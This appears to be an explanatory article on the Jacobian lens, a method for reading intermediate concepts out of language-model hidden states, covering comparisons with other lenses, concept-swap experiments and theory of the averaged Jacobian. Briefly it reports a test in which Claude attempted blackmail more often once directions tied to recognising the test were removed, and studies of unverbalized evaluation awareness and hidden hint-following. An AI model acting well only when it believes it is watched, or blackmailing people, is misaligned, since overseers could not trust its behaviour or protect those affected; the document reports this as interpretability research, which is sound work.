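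$$\frac{w^{\mathsf T}\, \Gamma J_\ell h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ holds the learned gains and $r$ is the root mean square. The divisor $r$ is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the dot product of the hidden state with each token's direction, $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{\mathsf T} w$. Computing the Jacobians takes $d_{\text{model}}$ backward passes per text, but this only has to be done once per model. After that, reading a hidden state takes one multiplication by $J_\ell$ plus the usual unembedding.

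Jacobians are averaged over texts because the Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with that text's use of the concept. Suppose that nudging a hidden state toward "France" raises the logit of "France" by 1 in each of ten texts. It also raises one other word by 3 in each text, and that word is different every time, such as "Paris" where the text asks for a capital and "French" where it asks for a language. In any single text, the specific answer rises three times as much as "France". Averaged over all ten, "France" still rises by 1, while each answer rises by only 0.3.

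The average identifies the concept here because the ten texts use it in different ways. If the capital were the answer in nine of them, "Paris" would have the highest average, 2.7. So the choice of texts could matter, although Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they restricted the kind of text or left out certain positions.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn hidden states into words. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies only the final rescaling and unembedding, as if the middle layers used the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens trains a linear map with a bias term for each layer, so that the decoded words match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

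On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depths. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward and mostly skipped the intermediate steps.

Neel Nanda (2026) explains the difference between a trained map and a Jacobian in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. A trained map learns to predict what the model is likely to represent by the last layer, so it picks up every concept that usually goes along with the current one. A Jacobian measures which outputs would become more likely if the hidden state held slightly more of a concept. Because the change is tiny, it doesn't set off the further processing that would produce the associated concepts.

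Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts whose known intermediate concepts appeared in neither the text nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other methods did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step recall and word association, and larger for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they consider an advantage because the lens is meant to read the steps before the answer.

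The Jacobian lens's gain over the plain unembedding can be modest in other models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B holds internally but doesn't give. The Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts and the plain unembedding on 21, both between 61% and 94% of the model's depth.

The readouts also fail at both ends of the network. In roughly the first third of the Claude models they are mostly noise, and after about 92% of the depth they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that the early layers hold concepts that the averaged matrix fails to decode. But a test that doesn't use the lens suggests that the model itself changes at about 38% of the depth. When they replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings, the hidden state followed the proportions of the blend in early layers, but from that depth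 onward it settled close to one country or the other.

### Swapping one concept for another

A sensible list of words is only plausible. To test whether the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another inside the network. If the columns of $V$ are the lens directions for two words, they compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde c - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two directions in the hidden state, and $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same.

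One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is like a minimal pair inside the model, since the text stays fixed and the changed concept has a different correct answer.

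The direction for "spider" might work only because it overlaps with the direction for "8". If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against the overlap explanation. However, in his team's replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

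In a second control, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they kept the lens part at its original values.

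The results were weaker when one swap had to work for many questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the hidden state. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

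For the arithmetic problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 ranked first in the lens readout from Opus 4.5 at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each value affected the answer at these same depths. Nanda found this order particularly convincing because vectors built from simple differences in average activations reproduced it without the lens.

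An experiment with a rhyme also persuaded him. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so it did more than make the model write "light".

He has less trust in the experiments with long generated answers. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But removing the directions could also have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, and their absence could have changed what it wrote next.

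### Predicting later tokens

Gurnee and colleagues varied most parts of the method. They tried freezing the attention weights, taking medians instead of means, stopping one layer before the end, and using only the same position or only later ones. The results were fairly similar, though freezing the attention weights sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect. Ten texts were enough to outperform both older lenses, and using up to 1,000 brought only modest improvements.

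Nanda sees a bigger difference in the use of later positions. He attributes much of the gain over the logit lens to them, because the versions restricted to the same position only mildly outperformed it in the measured tests. For example, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model probably retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next word. A derivative of the prediction at "Jordan" could easily miss it, but a derivative of the prediction at "of" would include it.

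In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried a similar separation on Qwen3-8B. They counted the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The average count was 18.7 with the full lens, 17.1 with same-position Jacobians only and 15.0 with later positions only. Each part alone recovered most of the concepts, so later positions were clearly not the only source of readable concepts in this model. They didn't include the logit lens, so the result doesn't directly contradict Nanda.

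The lens may also work only in capable models. A forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, whether its matrices were averaged over 30 texts or 150. Poor prediction of the output isn't surprising, given the results on Claude, but it also did worse than the logit lens on a task that should have favoured it, which is more of a problem. GPT-2 may do too little multi-step reasoning to have intermediate concepts worth reading, or the replication may contain a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the effect depends on model size.

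### Missed concepts and false positives

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest match it could give was "phot". Nanda expects many important concepts to have no single-token name. He also expects false positives, because averaging over ordinary text gives a crude, noisy estimate of each direction. The noise matters more for interventions, because removing an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also adds more of the error.

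The concepts researchers find can depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda's team noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" in readouts for ambiguous sentences. Steering against the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. Nanda calls the results preliminary. If they hold up, an English-language model may have the same concept but no token that expresses it.

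Even when a concept has suitable names, the result depends on which ones a researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens at the start of a model's reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Anthropic's scoring method had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A score based on a longer word list reached 0.717, but ranged from 0.516 to 0.821. Both used the same lens, so a poor result with one word list doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

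A reader commenting on Nanda's review reported a similar test of Qwen2.5-7B, with a model that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control texts without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The reader described this as chance, but if the scores are AUCs, the whole interval is above the chance level of 0.5. This single informal result fits Nanda's advice to use the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them.

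### What survives the averaging

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the matrices in it. For example,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging the Jacobians removes the dominant direction that each individual matrix has. The comparison used 768 Jacobians from each of four open models, computed from the middle layer to the last layer one token later. In a two-dimensional plot of the 100 largest singular values, the average matrix looked unlike the individual ones. The dominant directions of a single text's Jacobian may therefore be absent from the lens.

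Their theory describes which directions remain. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian from a hidden state in context $c$ to the final state $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $r$ of length 1, they define its magnitude, its coherence across positions and its coherence across contexts:

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}\, r\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}\, r\rVert}{a}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}\, r\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}\, r\rVert}$$

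The magnitude is the average size of the response. Each coherence lies between 0 and 1, and falls when responses point in different directions and cancel. Multiplying the three makes the intermediate terms drop out, which leaves the gain of the averaged matrix:

$$\lVert J r \rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

(Their average starts one token later, so it omits the same-position term.)

Here is an invented case with two contexts. One hidden direction represents weather as the topic, and raises weather words by 1 in both. The other represents "hot". In ordinary text it moves the output by 3 toward "hot", and in a text that asks for opposites it moves the output by 3 toward "cold". The responses stay the same at all later positions. Then

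$$K_{\text{ordinary}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{opposites}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Direction | Magnitude | Coherence across positions | Coherence across contexts | Gain in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather as topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "hot", contexts equally common | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
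| "hot", ordinary text three times as common | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the two contexts are equally common, the effects of "hot" cancel in the average and it doesn't appear in the lens, even though its effect in each context is three times that of the topic. "Hot" would rank first in the Jacobian of either text alone. Reporting the magnitude next to the gain would reveal such cases.

Responses can cancel across positions in the same way. If a direction moves the output by 2 at one position and by −2 at the next, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose lenses that multiply the response at distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = \pi$, this flips the sign of every second response, so alternating effects add up and steady ones cancel. They suggest these lenses could pick out information that changes from word to word, such as syntax.

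The gain also doesn't measure how much of the hidden state's variance a direction explains. Suppose the hidden states in the example have a variance of 1 along the topic direction and 25 along "hot". The topic direction, which is the only one in the lens, then explains 1/26 of the variance, or about 4%. If the two variances were swapped, it would explain 96%, but the lens would be the same. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in Claude's hidden states. The theory is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it, because any other percentage would also be consistent with the theory.

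The formula for the gain is an identity, so no experiment could contradict it. But experiments still need to test whether one can predict the three factors from what a feature does. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, and changed how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated and how consistently the context revealed it. The lens generally ranked the variables as predicted. The results for context were noisier, and a variable that should have had no coherence across contexts had a substantial amount. Ostrow and colleagues haven't measured the three factors for known concepts in a real language model.

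The words in a readout are also one step removed from these directions. A token's lens direction is

$$J^{\mathsf T} w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot w)\, r_i$$

in the notation of the singular value decomposition, leaving out the final gains. A strong direction $r_1$ therefore enters the lens direction of every token whose row of $W$ overlaps with $u_1$. This may be one source of the false positives that Nanda expects.

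### The least-squares account

Yan and colleagues explain the lens differently. They treat the average final state at the current and later positions as a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$, and show that if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

This is a form of Stein's lemma. In one dimension, integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,(\log p)'(h)]$, where $p$ is the density of $h$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $(\log p)'(h) = -(h - \mu)/\sigma^2$. The right-hand side is then the covariance of $f(h)$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is the least-squares slope of $f(h)$ on $h$.

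Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Heavy tails can make the average derivative differ from the least-squares slope. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a standard Gaussian, both are 3. For a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has heavier tails, the average derivative is 6 and the slope is 12.

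Yan and colleagues analyze this error and find that it grows with distance from the last layer, as does the error from treating the network as linear. They suggest that the two errors together explain why early readouts fail. Another gap is that the final state at a later position depends on the other tokens in the text as well as on $h$.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues also suggests that the two sides of the equation differ in practice. To handle words with several tokens, they built a "template lens" from the average hidden states just before each of about 12,700 words. Stein's lemma relates this lens to the Jacobian lens, though the lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly. The template lens could read "photosynthesis" as a whole word, but in early layers it sometimes skipped ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. If the average Jacobian were close to a regression, we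 would expect the Jacobian lens to skip ahead too.

Yan and colleagues support their account with an improved lens. Most of the total squared size of the Jacobians comes from a small share of the position pairs, and keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised their average count of readable concepts from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5, and on two-step recall even the 20% version did slightly worse than the full lens. These results support their claim that a minority of pairs accounts for most of the lens's performance, but not the least-squares explanation, because Stein's lemma concerns the average over all the data, and selecting the largest Jacobians changes that average.

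### Which kinds of meaning the lens favours

The lens favours concepts, such as topics, countries, animals and planned words, that have a short name and push the output in much the same way across many texts and later positions. The lens suppresses meanings whose effect reverses with the context or changes from word to word. It also can't show how concepts relate to each other. For example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which.

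The model can also use information without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens's readout. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

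A concept can also appear in the readout and affect one task but not another. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language, with the author changing from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish. The swap therefore has to use the task one wants to explain.

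Negation would be a good further test. In the earlier story about a kitten, "white" could appear in the readout both when Cotton is white and when Cotton is not. If the readouts looked the same but the model answered "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, the lens would be showing the colour but missing the negation.
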